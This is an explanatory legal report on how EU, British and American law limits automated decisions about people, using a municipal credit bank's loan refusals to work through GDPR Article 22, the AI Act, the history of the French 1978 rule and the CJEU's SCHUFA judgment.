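# Legal limits on automated decisions: which parts need human judgement, and how sector rules set the boundary

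## Where legal limits on automated decisions come from

An automated decision is one that a technical system makes about a person without human involvement. The data can come from the person's own answers, from observation (such as a phone's location) or from inference, according to PANELFIT's *Right not to be Subject to Automated Decision-Making*. Banks, employers, tax offices and benefit agencies all use automated decisions. The law limits how far these decisions may go before a human has to take part, but rarely forbids them outright. The limit depends on the sector, the effect on the person and the kind of judgement each part of the decision needs.

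Suppose a woman applies on her bank's website for a loan of 8,000 euros. Software fetches her payment history from a credit bureau, computes a score, finds it below the bank's cut-off and sends a refusal, all in four seconds and without anyone at the bank seeing the file. The law could require an employee to read the application before the refusal goes out, or to review it only if she complains. It could also allow the bank to leave the case entirely to software, as long as the bank can explain the cut-off and take responsibility for it. Lawmakers have tried versions of all three approaches, and more than one can apply to the same refusal.

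The rest of this report refers often to two European Union laws: the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which has applied since May 2018, and the AI Act of 2024. The table defines terms that statutes and commentators use loosely.

| Term | Meaning | In the loan case |
|---|---|---|
| Solely automated decision | A decision about a person reached with no human involvement that could have changed the result | The refusal, since nobody saw the file |
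| Component | One separable step of a decision, such as establishing a fact, applying a standard or choosing a sanction | Reading the payment history; applying the cut-off |
| Contextual assessment | Judgement of the circumstances of the individual case that no rule can fully fix in advance | Whether her missed payments came from an illness that is now over |
| Discretion | Legal power to choose between several lawful outcomes once the conditions for acting are met | A public lender's power to waive an income limit |
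| Evaluative standard | A legal condition that needs judgement to apply, such as "reasonable", "hardship" or "medically necessary" | A rule that repayment must not cause "hardship" |
| Adverse decision | A decision that refuses, withdraws or reduces something the person wants or has | The refusal |
| Meaningful human involvement | Review by a person who has the information, competence, time and authority to reach a different result | A loan officer who reads the whole file and may lend despite the score |
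| Legal ground | The statute, contract or consent on which the law allows a solely automated decision | The loan contract she is seeking |
| Safeguards | Protections owed to the person, such as notice, explanation, a chance to be heard, human review and a way to contest | A chance to explain the missed payments |
| Profiling | Automated use of personal data to evaluate or predict something about a person | The score |
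| Special-category data | Data the GDPR protects more strictly, such as data on health, ethnic origin, religion or sexual orientation | A record of the illness |
| High-risk AI system | A system that the AI Act subjects to extra duties because of its use, including human oversight | The scoring model, if it counts as AI |
| Automation bias | The tendency of people to accept a machine's output without enough scrutiny | An officer who confirms every refusal the software proposes |

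### Four sources, one decision

Data-protection law is the most general source, because it applies to any organisation that processes personal data, in any sector. Article 22 of the GDPR, reproduced in Eduverse's *Automated individual decision-making*, gives people a right not to be subject to a solely automated decision that has legal effects for them or affects them in a similarly significant way. Each element of that rule is a separate legal test with its own case law. *The European Union general data protection regulation* (Hoofnagle, van der Sloot and Zuiderveen Borgesius, 2019) traces the difference between European and American law to the 1970s, when both started from the same principles of fair information practice. Europe applied those principles to all public and private processing, while the United States applied them in earnest only to government and credit reporting. The starting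 point for a bank is therefore a sector statute in the United States and the general rule in Europe.

AI-specific law regulates the system directly and the decision only indirectly. The AI Act's duties for high-risk systems include technical documentation and human oversight, and a company that builds or uses a scoring model must meet them before any particular customer applies. Legiscope, a compliance vendor, says these duties apply in addition to those under Article 22.

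Sector statutes govern credit, insurance, employment, health care, policing and many other areas. In *Discrimination, artificial intelligence, and algorithmic decision-making*, a study for the Council of Europe, Zuiderveen Borgesius (2018) argues that new rules on AI should mostly be sector-specific because different sectors put different values at stake. Some sector rules apply whether or not a computer was involved in the decision. Under Article 17 of the EU's Digital Services Act, an online platform that suspends an account for breach of its terms must give the user a statement of reasons, even if a moderator did it by hand. If software played a role, the platform must disclose that too.

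General public law long predates computers and binds only public authorities. An authority with discretion has to consider the individual case and usually has to give reasons. In *Minding the machine*, Bygrave (2000) observed that the European rule on automated decisions resembles administrative law more than the rest of data protection law, since it regulates a type of decision rather than the handling of data. He expected the rule to matter more in the private sector because citizens in many countries could already appeal against government decisions, while borrowers refused by a bank often could not appeal. Public law can also attach harsher consequences to a missing step. A French amendment, set out in the Sénat's *Aperçu de l'amendement* (2022), proposed that an administrative decision be void if it lacked the required notice of algorithmic processing.

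These sources apply together, so a decision that complies with one can still be unlawful under another. Suppose the lender is a municipal credit bank whose statute lets it waive the income limit in cases of hardship. A law that authorises full automation and lays down safeguards may satisfy the GDPR, but an applicant could still challenge a refusal in public law if the bank never considered whether to waive the limit for hardship.

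A lawyers' guide on Mondaq, a legal publishing site, compares the GDPR with the American state rules that companies must prepare for from 2027. Genuine human review takes a decision outside Article 22 of the GDPR. California's rules work in much the same way, since they cover technology that substantially replaces human decision-making. In Colorado and Connecticut, the rules can cover a system even with genuine review if its output materially influences the decision or is a substantial factor in it. A company whose loan officers genuinely review its lending decisions may therefore fall outside Article 22 but still have duties in Colorado.

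### From a French ban to Article 22

Article 22 descends from a rule older than almost every system it now covers. The earliest data-protection statutes, such as the one in the German state of Hesse, did not address automated decisions. Djeffal (2020), in *The Normative Potential of the European Rule on Automated Decisions*, traces the idea to France, where a scandal broke out over SAFARI, a government project to link the records on every citizen through a single identifier. The government's bill of August 1976 prohibited courts and public administration from basing any decision that involved an appraisal of human conduct solely on automated processing.

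Parliament then reworked the bill. The final text is in the Sénat's *Projet de loi relatif à l'informatique, aux fichiers et aux libertés* (1977), and it became law in January 1978. The rule now covered private decisions too, but only where the processing produced a profile of the person or their personality. For courts, Parliament removed the word "sole", so a judge could not base a decision on such a profile even as one factor among several. A separate article gave everyone the right to know and contest the information and reasoning behind automated results used against them.

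Few countries followed France in restricting automated decisions before 1995; Bygrave could name only Spain and Portugal. Convention 108, the Council of Europe's data-protection treaty of 1981, did not address the subject. The European Commission's first proposal for a directive, in 1990, stayed close to the French wording and had no exceptions. The European Parliament wanted an exception for consent. The Commission rejected it in the amended proposal of 1992 but allowed automated decisions under a contract or a statute, with protections attached. It also limited the right to decisions that affect a person adversely.

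The final version, Article 15 of the 1995 Data Protection Directive, replaced the word "adversely" with a requirement of legal or significant effects. It applied only to processing meant to evaluate personal aspects such as creditworthiness, reliability or conduct. On Bygrave's reading, a bank evaluates nothing about its customer if it refuses to hand over cash because her account is empty, but it does if it refuses after a fully automated analysis of her payment history. Bygrave compared the right to a house of cards because it failed if any one of its conditions failed. The Future of Privacy Forum (2022), a think tank that collected the European cases, found that authorities and courts hardly enforced the rule until the GDPR replaced the Directive.

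Article 22 no longer mentions personal aspects, although Djeffal reports that some commentators still treat them as a condition. The article also brought consent back as a legal ground, provided the consent is explicit. The European Parliament's draft went much further. It would have barred profiling with legal or significant effects if it rested "solely or predominantly" on automated processing, and would have required human assessment. The compromise kept only the word "solely". The United Kingdom inherited Article 22 when it left the EU but has since replaced it with Articles 22A to 22D.

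### What the human is for

In 1990 the Commission wanted human involvement in automated decisions so that the people affected could participate. It argued that institutions that decide solely on a person's "data shadow" leave that person no way to influence the outcome. Bygrave sees a concern for human dignity behind this argument, and he suggests that being judged by a machine may in some circumstances be an injury in itself. If that is right, a borrower refused by software has a complaint even if her score was correct, because nobody listened to her.

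Accountability is an older argument. Djeffal quotes a 1977 French parliamentary report on a "flight from responsibility in the face of the computer", which its rapporteur feared most where a decision requires someone to interpret the law. The Commission returned to the theme in 1992, warning of what is known as automation bias: a machine's output looks so objective that a human decision-maker may give it too much weight.

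But the warning concerns people who take part in decisions and defer to the computer's output, and a rule against *solely* automated decisions covers these cases only if rubber-stamping counts as no involvement. The Conseil d'État, France's highest administrative court, addressed this gap in its 2014 study of digital technology and fundamental rights. According to a parliamentary question published by the Assemblée nationale, the study recommended confirming that human intervention must be real and not merely formal. Zuiderveen Borgesius makes the related point that many risks of discrimination are similar for fully and partly automated decisions, since the person approving the decision may lack the time, context or skill to disagree.

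Most people would give error correction as the first reason for requiring human judgement, but it is the weakest of the reasons. The French legislators themselves conceded that human decisions are fallible. While the GDPR was under negotiation, ACCIS (2015), an association of credit-reporting companies, argued that compulsory human assessment would lengthen waiting times or make credit at the shop counter impossible, and would increase the risk of bias. ACCIS had an obvious interest in saying so, but the worry about bias has some basis. Zuiderveen Borgesius recounts how a British medical school in the 1980s built a program to sort applicants based on its past admission files. The program discriminated against women and people with an immigrant background because the human selectors had done so before it. The case is a problem for both sides of the argument, since automation preserved a prejudice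 that came from people.

A reviewer improves accuracy only when they have something the system lacks, usually information about the case. In the loan example, that might be the illness behind the missed payments. Someone who reviewed the same score with no other facts would add little but delay. The dignity argument would still be a reason to let the woman speak to somebody, and under the accountability argument a named person or body would still have to answer for the cut-off.

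### Four forms of limit

The strictest form of legal limit is a ban. The clearest example is the French rule of 1978 for courts, which excluded a personality profile even as an aid to a human judge. Djeffal finds the same prohibition in the laws of Morocco and Senegal. A rule against solely automated decisions would allow a judge to weigh such a profile with everything else, but these laws forbid it.

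Conditional permission is far more common. Better Regulation's *Article 22 Automated individual decision-making, including profiling* reproduces the former British text, which shared its structure with the European one. That text allows a solely automated decision if it is necessary for a contract, authorised by a law that lays down safeguards, or based on the person's explicit consent. The bank in the example would probably rely on the loan contract, and would then have to show that full automation was necessary for it.

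A lawmaker can also require a human decision for adverse outcomes only. The Commission sketched this model in 1992, in a passage that Bygrave quotes. A lender could approve loans on the score alone, but after a bad score it might, for example, delay its final answer until it had made a "flesh and blood" study of the case. This saves staff time by limiting review to people who stand to lose. But nobody reviews approvals, even flawed ones. Bygrave imagines an applicant whom the software offers a loan on poor terms because it ignores a fact that would have earned her better ones.

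The lightest form of human involvement is review on request. When an automated decision is based on contract or consent, Article 22 of the GDPR entitles the person to obtain human intervention, express a view and contest the decision. A refused borrower must therefore ask for human review, and people who do not know they can ask will not get it. When a statute authorises the automated decision, it must include its own safeguards, which may differ from these.

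One text can contain several of these forms, and the difference between them sometimes depends on interpretation. The 1995 Directive required member states to grant a "right" but let them choose how. Belgium enacted a prohibition, while Norway, which also implemented the Directive, let organisations automate decisions until somebody objected. Commentators later disagreed about whether Article 22 is a prohibition or a right to object. In the bank's case, the answer determines whether the refusal was unlawful from the start or became unlawful only when the bank ignored the customer's complaint.

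### The order of work

The best way to start designing or assessing such a process is to divide the decision into components, because some need more judgement than others. In a loan refusal, for example, fetching a payment record needs no judgement, but deciding whether an illness excuses the missed payments needs a lot. The next step is to determine whether the decision counts as automated, which depends on what staff do in practice rather than on their role as described in the procedure manual.

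If Article 22 applies to a decision, the organisation needs a legal ground and the safeguards that go with it. Whether or not Article 22 applies, the organisation then has to check the sector rule, and public law if the decision-maker is a public authority, because Colorado's rules and the French court ban also cover decisions made by people. The human step is worth designing only after these checks, when the designer knows which component needs a person, what that person must be able to see, and what they must have the power to change.

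## Dividing a decision into parts and finding those that need contextual assessment

Suppose the municipal credit bank works under a statute with two rules. The bank must lend to any resident of the municipality who has a net income of at least 1,200 euros a month and can reasonably be expected to repay, and it may waive the income limit in cases of hardship. A refusal looks like one decision to the applicant, but the bank takes about eight steps to reach it.

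### Listing the steps

The designer begins by listing every step between the first piece of data and the effect on the applicant. *Reviewable Automated Decision-Making* (2021) explains that administrative law treats a decision as a process that begins before the moment of choice and has consequences after it. People tend to forget the steps that no statute mentions, such as choosing which applications get a fraud check, which data to train the scoring model on and where to set the cut-off. The paper also points out that the duty to consider everything relevant and nothing irrelevant can apply to training a model as well as to using it, so the choice of training data belongs on the list.

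Each step is listed with the legal phrase that governs it, copied from the statute because the procedure manual may have turned "may" into "will". If the sector statute has no phrase for a step, general law still applies. If no text from either source can be found for a step, the bank may have invented a rule.

Each step is then labelled as a calculation, a finding of fact, the application of an evaluative standard, an exercise of discretion, or a balancing of interests. A calculation gives the same answer whoever does it, once the inputs are fixed, and a finding of fact settles whether something is true. Evaluative standards and discretion are easy to confuse. *Artificial Intelligence and Administrative Discretion* (Covilla, 2024) distinguishes them with an invented rule under which a local health authority that finds rotten fruit in a shop must close the shop, impose a fine or publicise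 the matter in the local newspaper. No law defines "rotten", so the official must apply an evaluative standard to decide whether the fruit is rotten. Choosing among the three sanctions is discretion. Courts may treat the two differently. Spanish lawyers dispute whether a condition like "rotten" has only one right answer, but Spanish judges accept any of the permitted sanctions if the authority justifies its choice. German law excludes both kinds of judgement from fully automated administrative acts.

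For the credit bank, the finished list might look like this.

| Step | Governing text | Kind | Where a human is needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fetch the payment record | Data-protection rules on accuracy | Finding of fact | After the step, if the applicant disputes the record |
| Select applications for a fraud check | Nothing in the lending statute; data-protection and equal-treatment law | Balancing of interests | Before the step, to set the criteria; after it, before a flag harms anyone |
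| Confirm residence | "resident of the municipality" | Finding of fact | At the step, if the evidence conflicts |
| Compare income with the limit | "at least 1,200 euros a month" | Calculation | Not at all |
| Compute the score | "reasonably be expected to repay" | Evaluative standard | Before the step, to choose and test the model |
| Apply the cut-off | The same phrase | Evaluative standard | Before the step, to set it; after it, for applicants who fall below |
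| Consider a waiver | "may waive", "in cases of hardship" | Evaluative standard, then discretion | At the step |
| Send the refusal | Duty to give reasons | Calculation, once the reasons exist | After the step, if the applicant asks for review |

The credit score is the entry most likely to get the wrong label. The bank calculates it, but uses it to decide whether somebody can reasonably be expected to repay. The label has to depend on that legal question, whatever technique the bank uses to answer it.

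The last column matters because the legal effect of human work depends on when it happens. The Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), the British data-protection regulator, says in its draft guidance *What does the UK GDPR say about ADM?* (2026) that a human must be involved before the organisation applies the decision to the person, while the reviewer can still change it. On that view, designing or building the system does not count, so an officer who sets the cut-off in January is not involved in a refusal in June. A review after the refusal has taken effect may be a valuable safeguard, but it does not change how the bank made the decision.

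Some governments base the human's role on the impact of the decision. Canada's directive on automated decisions, as quoted in its 2021 wording by *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2021), required a human to make the final decision when a federal decision was likely to have a high or very high impact. It also required specific points of human intervention during the process. This is sensible, because a person involved only at the end may find that software has already determined the outcome.

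### Splitting a process does not split its effect

The AI Act's rules for a system also depend on which part of a process it performs. Systems that assess people's creditworthiness are normally high-risk, but Article 6(3) allows exemptions. The law firm Cuatrecasas lists four grounds: performing a narrow procedural task, improving the result of work a human has already completed, detecting patterns in decisions without replacing human assessment, or preparing for an assessment. Software that only sorts uploaded payslips by type might qualify.

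The European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026) would stop a supplier from splitting a scoring system into small pieces and claiming an exemption for each. The law firm Freshfields reads the draft as keeping a component outside the high-risk class only if it is genuinely separable, is strictly procedural or preparatory, and does not contribute to the high-risk purpose. Cuatrecasas, another law firm, adds that the exemptions fall away if the components' joint outputs materially influence an individual decision. The AI Act itself denies the exemptions to any system that profiles people. A designer should therefore divide the decision into small steps to find where judgement is needed, but assess the steps' combined effect on the applicant.

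Companies sometimes divide processes for other reasons, and the result can look deceptively similar. Rodríguez Arias, Chouliaras and de la Chica (2026), in *When Not to Automate*, present a protocol from the Santander AI Lab, a bank's research group, and illustrate it with a loan process of five subtasks. Law enters the protocol mainly as a score for "regulatory exposure" between 0 and 1:

exposure = 0.4 × consequences + 0.4 × jurisdiction + 0.2 × cost of reversal

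The jurisdiction term in the score includes whether regulators require a human, and a role that scores 0.70 or more gets human supervision. Suppose consequences are 0.4, jurisdiction has its maximum value of 1 and the cost of reversal is 0.5. The weighted score is then 0.16 + 0.40 + 0.10 = 0.66, so the role does not get human supervision under this test, even though a regulator may require it. Elsewhere in the protocol, a yes/no flag for legally required review switches off a warning that too much of the process is automated. The score may help a bank decide whether automation is worth its long-term costs, but it cannot replace the column of legal text, because a legal duty still applies in full when the other risks are low.

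### Questions that mark a sensitive part

The labels are easier to assign after asking a few questions about the wording and the people affected. The most obvious question is whether the text leaves a choice or uses an evaluative standard. "May waive" leaves a choice, while "shall lend" does not. "Reasonably" is a standard, as is "objective and reasonable justification" in European human-rights law. A policy that puts a protected group at a disadvantage is not discriminatory if it has such a justification, and whether it has one depends on all the circumstances of the case, as Zuiderveen Borgesius (2020) notes in *Strengthening legal protection against discrimination by algorithms and artificial intelligence*. Software can calculate that the bank's cut-off refuses more women than men, but deciding whether the difference is lawful requires an argument about the cut-off's aims and the alternatives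 to it.

Facts can also need contextual assessment if the evidence is contested or depends on credibility. The Refugee Convention protects a person with a "well-founded fear of being persecuted", and often the main evidence of the fear is the applicant's own account, so an official has to decide whether to believe her. Checking the register is usually enough to establish that someone is a "resident of the municipality", but not when the register and the tenancy agreement give different addresses.

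Other parts of a decision require weighing, usually signalled by words such as "hardship" or "proportionate". The British Equality Act permits some disadvantageous practices that are "a proportionate means of achieving a legitimate aim", so somebody has to compare the aim with the harm. *Human Control and Discretion in AI-driven Decision-making in Government* (Mitrou, Janssen and Loukis, 2021) lists four signs that a government decision needs more human control: it involves balancing competing values, rights and interests; its inputs are numerous and partly unstructured or unknown in advance; its rules are learned from past data that lack those inputs; and there is doubt about which law applies. The paper also warns that applying uniform criteria to every case may be an unlawful misuse of discretion, for example if the credit bank programs its software never to waive the limit for anyone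 with three missed payments.

A step can also be sensitive because of its consequences, even if its wording is mechanical. Article 17 of the Digital Services Act covers the "suspension or termination" of a user's account. A platform can lift a mistaken suspension the next morning, but if termination deletes ten years of messages, a successful complaint will not restore them. Adverse and irreversible outcomes are a reason to have a person review the decision before it takes effect, even if every earlier step was a calculation.

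The last question is whether children, vulnerable people or special-category data are involved. Article 6 of the GDPR allows some processing in an organisation's legitimate interests unless the person's own interests override them, "in particular where the data subject is a child". The ICO considers that an online game is likely to affect children significantly if it profiles them as they play and offers them personalised advantages to keep them playing, although film recommendations usually have no significant effect on viewers. British law is stricter about health data. It bars a solely automated decision based even partly on such data unless the person explicitly consents, or a contract or statute supports the decision and a condition of substantial public interest is also met. If the credit bank invites applicants to explain that an illness caused their missed payments, it can judge them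 more fairly, but it also brings health data into the decision.

A designer can use a yes to one of these questions to identify which step to examine, and whether it lacks judgement at the step or protection before the outcome takes effect. A yes does not prove that the law requires a human, since a statute may authorise full automation with safeguards.

### The four-stage model

*A model for types and levels of human interaction with automation* (Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens, 2000) divides a task into four functions: acquiring information, analysing it, selecting a decision and carrying it out. At the credit bank, these are fetching the payment record, computing the score, choosing whether to lend, and sending the letter. Each function can lie anywhere between fully manual and fully automatic. The model is meant to provide an objective basis for choosing which functions to automate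 and how far.

The model helps a lawyer identify exactly where a human is involved. A clerk who types in the applicant's details makes acquisition partly manual, but the other three functions can still be fully automatic, and the ICO treats such a process as automated. Parasuraman and colleagues also proposed judging a design mainly by its effects on the remaining people's workload, awareness of the situation, complacency and loss of skill. A loan officer may have full authority to lend despite a low score but, after a year of seeing only high scorers, be poor at recognising when to use it, which a check of her formal powers would not reveal.

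The model is too coarse to use as a legal tool. "Selecting a decision" covers both evaluative standards and discretion, which raise different legal issues. A score counts as "analysis", which sounds preparatory, but it may already answer the statutory question. Because the sequence starts with incoming information, it has no obvious place for the person who chose the cut-off or decided whose file to inspect. The model also describes the operator, while much of the law concerns the applicant, who may be entitled to a hearing and to reasons.

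Researchers in the model's own field also have some doubts about it. Jamieson and Skraaning, replying to Kaber, agreed with him that such models may not describe how operators behave in complex systems. They wanted research to focus on the problems of real workplaces instead of artificial tasks. The four functions are therefore a useful checklist for finding where a person takes part in a decision, but weak evidence of how well that person will perform.

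### A filter in front of the human

Suppose the credit bank receives 1,000 applications, all from people above the income limit. Software refuses the 600 with the lowest scores and passes the other 400 to a loan officer, who reads every file, approves 320 and refuses 80. The bank can truthfully claim that a human approved every loan, but no one read the file in 600 of the 680 refusals (88%).

Sixty of the 1,000 people missed payments because of an illness that is now over. An officer who knew this would lend to 48 of them, or 80%. But the missed payments lower their scores, and the filter refuses 50 of the 60, including 40 to whom the officer would have lent. She sees the other ten and lends to eight. An audit of her work would therefore find the correct approval rate for this group, 80%, while the true rate is 8 in 60, or 13%. Better training or more time would not recover the 40 lost loans,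 because she never sees those files.

The bank could change which files the officer reviews. Suppose the form includes a question about whether anything explains the missed payments, and 90 of the 600 low scorers answer yes, including 36 of the 40. If the software sends those 90 to the officer, she reads 490 files instead of 400, about 23% more, and has a chance to find 36 of the 40. The other 510 refusals are still solely automated, so the bank needs a legal ground and safeguards for them.

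Binns and Veale (2021), in *Is That Your Final Decision?*, identified five complications in applying Article 22 to a process with several stages, and all five appear in this example. Human input that looks adequate overall can miss some people, in this case the 600. It is unclear whether the decision is the filter's result or the refusal letter. It is also unclear whether potential harm to any applicant is enough to make an effect significant, or only actual harm. An early automated step can rule out later outcomes, however good the human work that follows. Focusing on the final step also draws attention away from the earlier ones. Hildebrandt, who reviewed the article for Jotwell in 2022, thought this last complication perhaps the most important, because earlier automated steps shape the options available to the human who decides. The 400 applicants who pass the filter are affected too if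 the officer sees their scores before she opens their files.

Binns and Veale doubted that courts or regulators could find clear, fair and consistent interpretations for many realistic cases. On the question of significance, the ICO has since advised organisations to apply the safeguards to every decision if they cannot confidently separate the people who will be seriously affected from the rest.

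It is harder to identify which step counts as the decision. Davis and Schwemer (2023), in *Rethinking Decisions under Article 22 of the GDPR*, argue for a broad reading that includes recommendations and other steps leading to a particular result. The GDPR does not define "decision", but under recital 71 the term may include a "measure". Davis and Schwemer test their reading on an imagined tool called LEGALESE, which finds similar past cases for an official deciding on, say, a welfare benefit. They acknowledge the objection that their reading makes the word "solely" in Article 22 superfluous. This seems a strong objection to including LEGALESE, since the official can read the old cases and still decide differently. It is much weaker against the bank's filter, because no official decides anything for the 600. In its SCHUFA judgment of December 2023, the EU's Court of Justice adopted part of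 the broad reading by treating a credit score as a decision if the lender draws strongly on it.

Early filters are common in recruitment. SCL's *ICO consults on updated guidance on automation in recruitment* reports the ICO's finding that many employers who automate hiring probably rely on solely automated decisions for part of the process. It is less clear whether Article 22 covers a filter that selects people for inspection without refusing them anything. Lawyers for the Dutch state advised in March 2024 that automated risk selection of tax returns and benefit applications could well fall under the article. The government then consulted the data-protection authority, the Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens, which replied in *Advies artikel 22 AVG en geautomatiseerde selectie-instrumenten* (2024). The Staatssecretaris van Justitie en Veiligheid's *Verwerking en bescherming persoonsgegevens* (2025)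 records that a member of parliament was still asking in January 2025 whether the Court of Justice took a stricter view than the authority.

### Plain rules and unclear cases

Labelling a step as a calculation assumes that the rule needs no interpretation. The legal philosopher H. L. A. Hart questioned this in 1958 with the example of a rule that forbids vehicles in a park. A car is plainly a vehicle, but somebody has to decide whether roller skates are. The bank's income limit of 1,200 euros is exact, but "net income" may or may not include the money that an applicant's brother sends her in some months. *Automated legal reasoning with discretion to act using s(LAW)* (2024) argues that most procedures in Spanish administration need someone to interpret the rules, even if the authority has no discretion. One exception it gives is adding up five years of active service for a university teacher.

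Hart also accepted that rules have a core of clear cases, which is enough for the method to work. The bank can decide once whether regular family support counts as income, record who decided it and let the software apply the answer. Cases nobody foresaw then need a way to reach a person. This is difficult if the web form has a single box for income, because the applicant has to resolve the doubt herself and the software receives an ordinary number with no sign that anything was unclear. An option to say "I am not sure" would send her case to a person.

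Interpretations also go out of date. Mitrou and colleagues describe a public body that tested an AI tool to support housing benefit decisions but abandoned it because the legislation changed too often for the tool to estimate income in advance. The bank should therefore date the label "calculation" and check it whenever the statute or the case law changes.

### Whether software can assess context

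Another objection is that some steps need contextual assessment, but not necessarily by a person. The American scholars Coglianese and Lehr argued in 2017 that government agencies could use machine learning within the established principles of administrative law. Covilla makes a similar argument about discretion. An official who picks fruit sellers for inspection already relies on correlations, such as which kinds of shop have had problems before, and an algorithm can find such patterns too. Covilla concludes that in specific cases software can evaluate the context, provided the authority still takes due care, gives reasons and faces judicial review.

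The technical side of this argument has become stronger since 2021, when Mitrou and colleagues could treat unstructured information as a reason for human control. A language model can now read a letter about an illness and pick out the dates that explain missed payments, so legal limits that depend on software being unable to read such letters will not last.

A better reply is that the bank can check its predictions of repayment against what borrowers later repaid, whereas no later event will show whether an applicant's hardship deserved a waiver. The repayment check covers only the 320 people who received a loan, since those refused never had the chance to repay. A model trained on past waivers would learn what earlier officers tended to do, including their prejudices, as happened with the British medical school's program.

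*Reviewable Automated Decision-Making* notes that a decision-maker named by law may take advice but cannot delegate the decision entirely to someone else. A child-welfare study, *A Framework of High-Stakes Algorithmic Decision-Making for the Public Sector* (2021), divides caseworkers' discretion into professional expertise, value judgements and heuristics (practical rules of thumb). Software may come to match people on expertise and heuristics. How well it performs does not matter for value judgements, because the statute gave those choices to an authority that is accountable for them.

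Automating a discretionary step often moves the choice from one person to another. If an analyst lowers the bank's cut-off so that the filter refuses 500 applicants instead of 600, another 100 people get a human assessment. The analyst exercises more judgement in making that change than any loan officer does in a day, and may not know that the words "reasonably be expected to repay" govern the change. Mitrou and colleagues cite other scholars' warning that decision-support systems may hide discretionary power in this way. Covilla reports that an Estonian draft law would have made the shift official by letting expert systems exercise discretion under internal guidelines that list the permitted alternatives.

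The ICO's guidance shows how such a choice can avoid legal scrutiny. If a business decides in advance which payment cards it accepts, the regulator regards each rejected card as the result of a human decision. But if a lettings platform's software evaluates people's rental history and behaviour and then blocks some of them, the system is making the decision, and the designer's work does not count as human involvement. The bank's analyst is in the same position as the platform's designer. Her work affected 1,000 outcomes, but it does not legally count as human involvement in any of them.

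The Spanish s(LAW) project suggests one way to keep the choice with the authority. In its example of allocating school places, software checks the fixed conditions and lists the lawful options with a justification for each, and the school chooses. If the bank prefers a cut-off, it can at least make setting it a separate step, with the statutory phrase beside it, a named person authorised to set it, written reasons, and a way to refer applicants to the loan officer when the cut-off does not suit their case.

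## Testing whether a decision counts as automated

Article 22 of the GDPR may cover the credit bank's 600 unread refusals, and perhaps also the 400 cases in which an officer sees the score. It applies only if there is a decision, the decision is based solely on automated processing, and it has a legal or similarly significant effect on the person. The rest of the GDPR still applies even if Article 22 does not.

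### The three conditions of Article 22(1)

Recital 71, part of the GDPR's explanatory preamble, gives the automatic refusal of an online credit application as an example of a decision, so each of the 600 refusals meets the first condition. If the bank calculates that 4% of borrowers in one district fall behind on repayments, the condition is not met because the bank has not decided anything about any of them. Scores and fraud flags are harder to classify because they concern one person, but whoever produces them leaves the next step to somebody else.

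The usual guide to the other two conditions is WP251, a set of guidelines that the EU's data-protection authorities adopted in 2018. A refusal that software sends without anyone reading the file is based solely on automated processing. A refusal that software recommends is not, if an officer also weighs other factors before deciding. The processing need not evaluate anyone's personality or habits. WP251 gives the example of a speeding fine based purely on camera evidence, which is automated but does not necessarily involve profiling.

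A decision has a legal effect if it changes someone's rights or legal status, for example by cancelling a contract or denying a statutory benefit. Refusing someone credit or a job can have a similarly significant effect. The test in WP251 is whether the decision could seriously affect the person's circumstances, behaviour or choices, have a lasting impact, or lead to exclusion or discrimination. A fashion shop's advertisement shown to women of a certain age in Brussels would not normally meet this test. Repeated advertisements for high-interest loans might meet it if the advertiser aims them at people in financial difficulty.

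Article 22 can apply to favourable decisions too. A loan approval creates a contract, which is a legal effect, so an approval that nobody checked can be covered even though the borrower has no complaint.

### The SCHUFA judgment

SCHUFA is a private German credit agency that gives lenders information about consumers. It scores a person by grouping her with people who have similar characteristics and assuming that she will behave as they have. A lender refused a loan to a woman known in the court papers as OQ after SCHUFA had sent it negative information about her. She asked SCHUFA to disclose the data it held on her and to erase entries she considered wrong. SCHUFA told her the score and described its method in broad terms, but withheld the individual factors and their weights as trade secrets. It added that its customers made the lending decisions.

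OQ complained to the data-protection commissioner of the state of Hesse, who rejected the complaint in June 2020. She went to the administrative court in Wiesbaden, which asked the Court of Justice of the European Union (CJEU) whether producing the score could itself be an automated decision. The CJEU answered in *OQ v Land Hessen* (2023), usually called the SCHUFA judgment. It was the Court's first opportunity to interpret Article 22, according to Verfassungsblog's *To Score Is to Decide* (2023).

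The judges gave "decision" a broad meaning that can include the result of a creditworthiness calculation. The second condition was met because nobody disputed that SCHUFA's scoring was profiling, and the Wiesbaden court's question had already described it as automated. On the third condition, the judges relied on the Wiesbaden court's factual finding that a bank refuses the loan in almost all cases when the score is too low, which means the score significantly affects the applicant. Producing the score is therefore itself an automated decision if the lender "draws strongly" on it.

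The CJEU supported this reading by pointing to the gap in protection that would otherwise arise. If the score were only preparatory and the bank alone made a decision, OQ could not demand an explanation of the scoring logic from SCHUFA, because SCHUFA would have made no automated decision. The bank might owe her that explanation but generally would not have the information. The three-party arrangement would then let the parties get around Article 22.

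The judges also settled the old dispute about whether Article 22 is a prohibition or a right to object. They called it "a prohibition in principle", so an automated refusal without a legal ground is unlawful even if the person never invokes the article.

### What a human signature is worth

SCHUFA argued that somebody else makes the decision. After the judgment, a credit agency cannot rely on this defence if its customers nearly always follow the score, even if a bank employee signs every refusal. The Court treats producing the score as a decision, and the employee signs after that.

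The CJEU did not rule on whether the bank's refusal of OQ's loan was also solely automated. The bank can still argue that its employee took a real decision, but it needs evidence of what she did. Laux and Ruschemeier (2025), in *Automation Bias in the AI Act*, write that the law may assume that a human decides when a machine actually sets the direction of the decision. They add that automation bias is hard to prove in a particular case, because for many decisions nobody can identify the correct, unbiased answer. A bank is therefore unlikely to find direct proof that an officer thought for herself, but it can keep indirect evidence, such as how often officers depart from the score, which documents they open and what reasons they record.

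### What remains disputed

The main open question is how strong the reliance must be. The court used two phrases, "draws strongly" and "a determining role", without explaining whether they mean the same thing or giving a percentage. A bank that refuses 98 of every 100 low scorers is close to the facts in SCHUFA, but it is unclear whether refusing 60 would be enough.

The refusal rate among low scorers is also weak evidence that a bank relies on the score. Suppose two banks each refuse 98 of 100 low scorers. Officers at the first bank see the score and confirm it. Officers at the second decide from payslips and bank statements and see the score only afterwards, but the results match because people with low scores tend to have weak files. A court that looked at the rate alone would treat the two banks alike, even though only the first uses the score. The second bank should therefore keep records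 showing that its officers decided before they saw the score.

A credit agency may not know how lenders use its scores. Under the Court's reasoning, the same score could be a decision when one lender receives it but only information when another does. The agency could ask lenders how often they lend to people with low scores, but lenders have little reason to volunteer figures that create duties for the agency.

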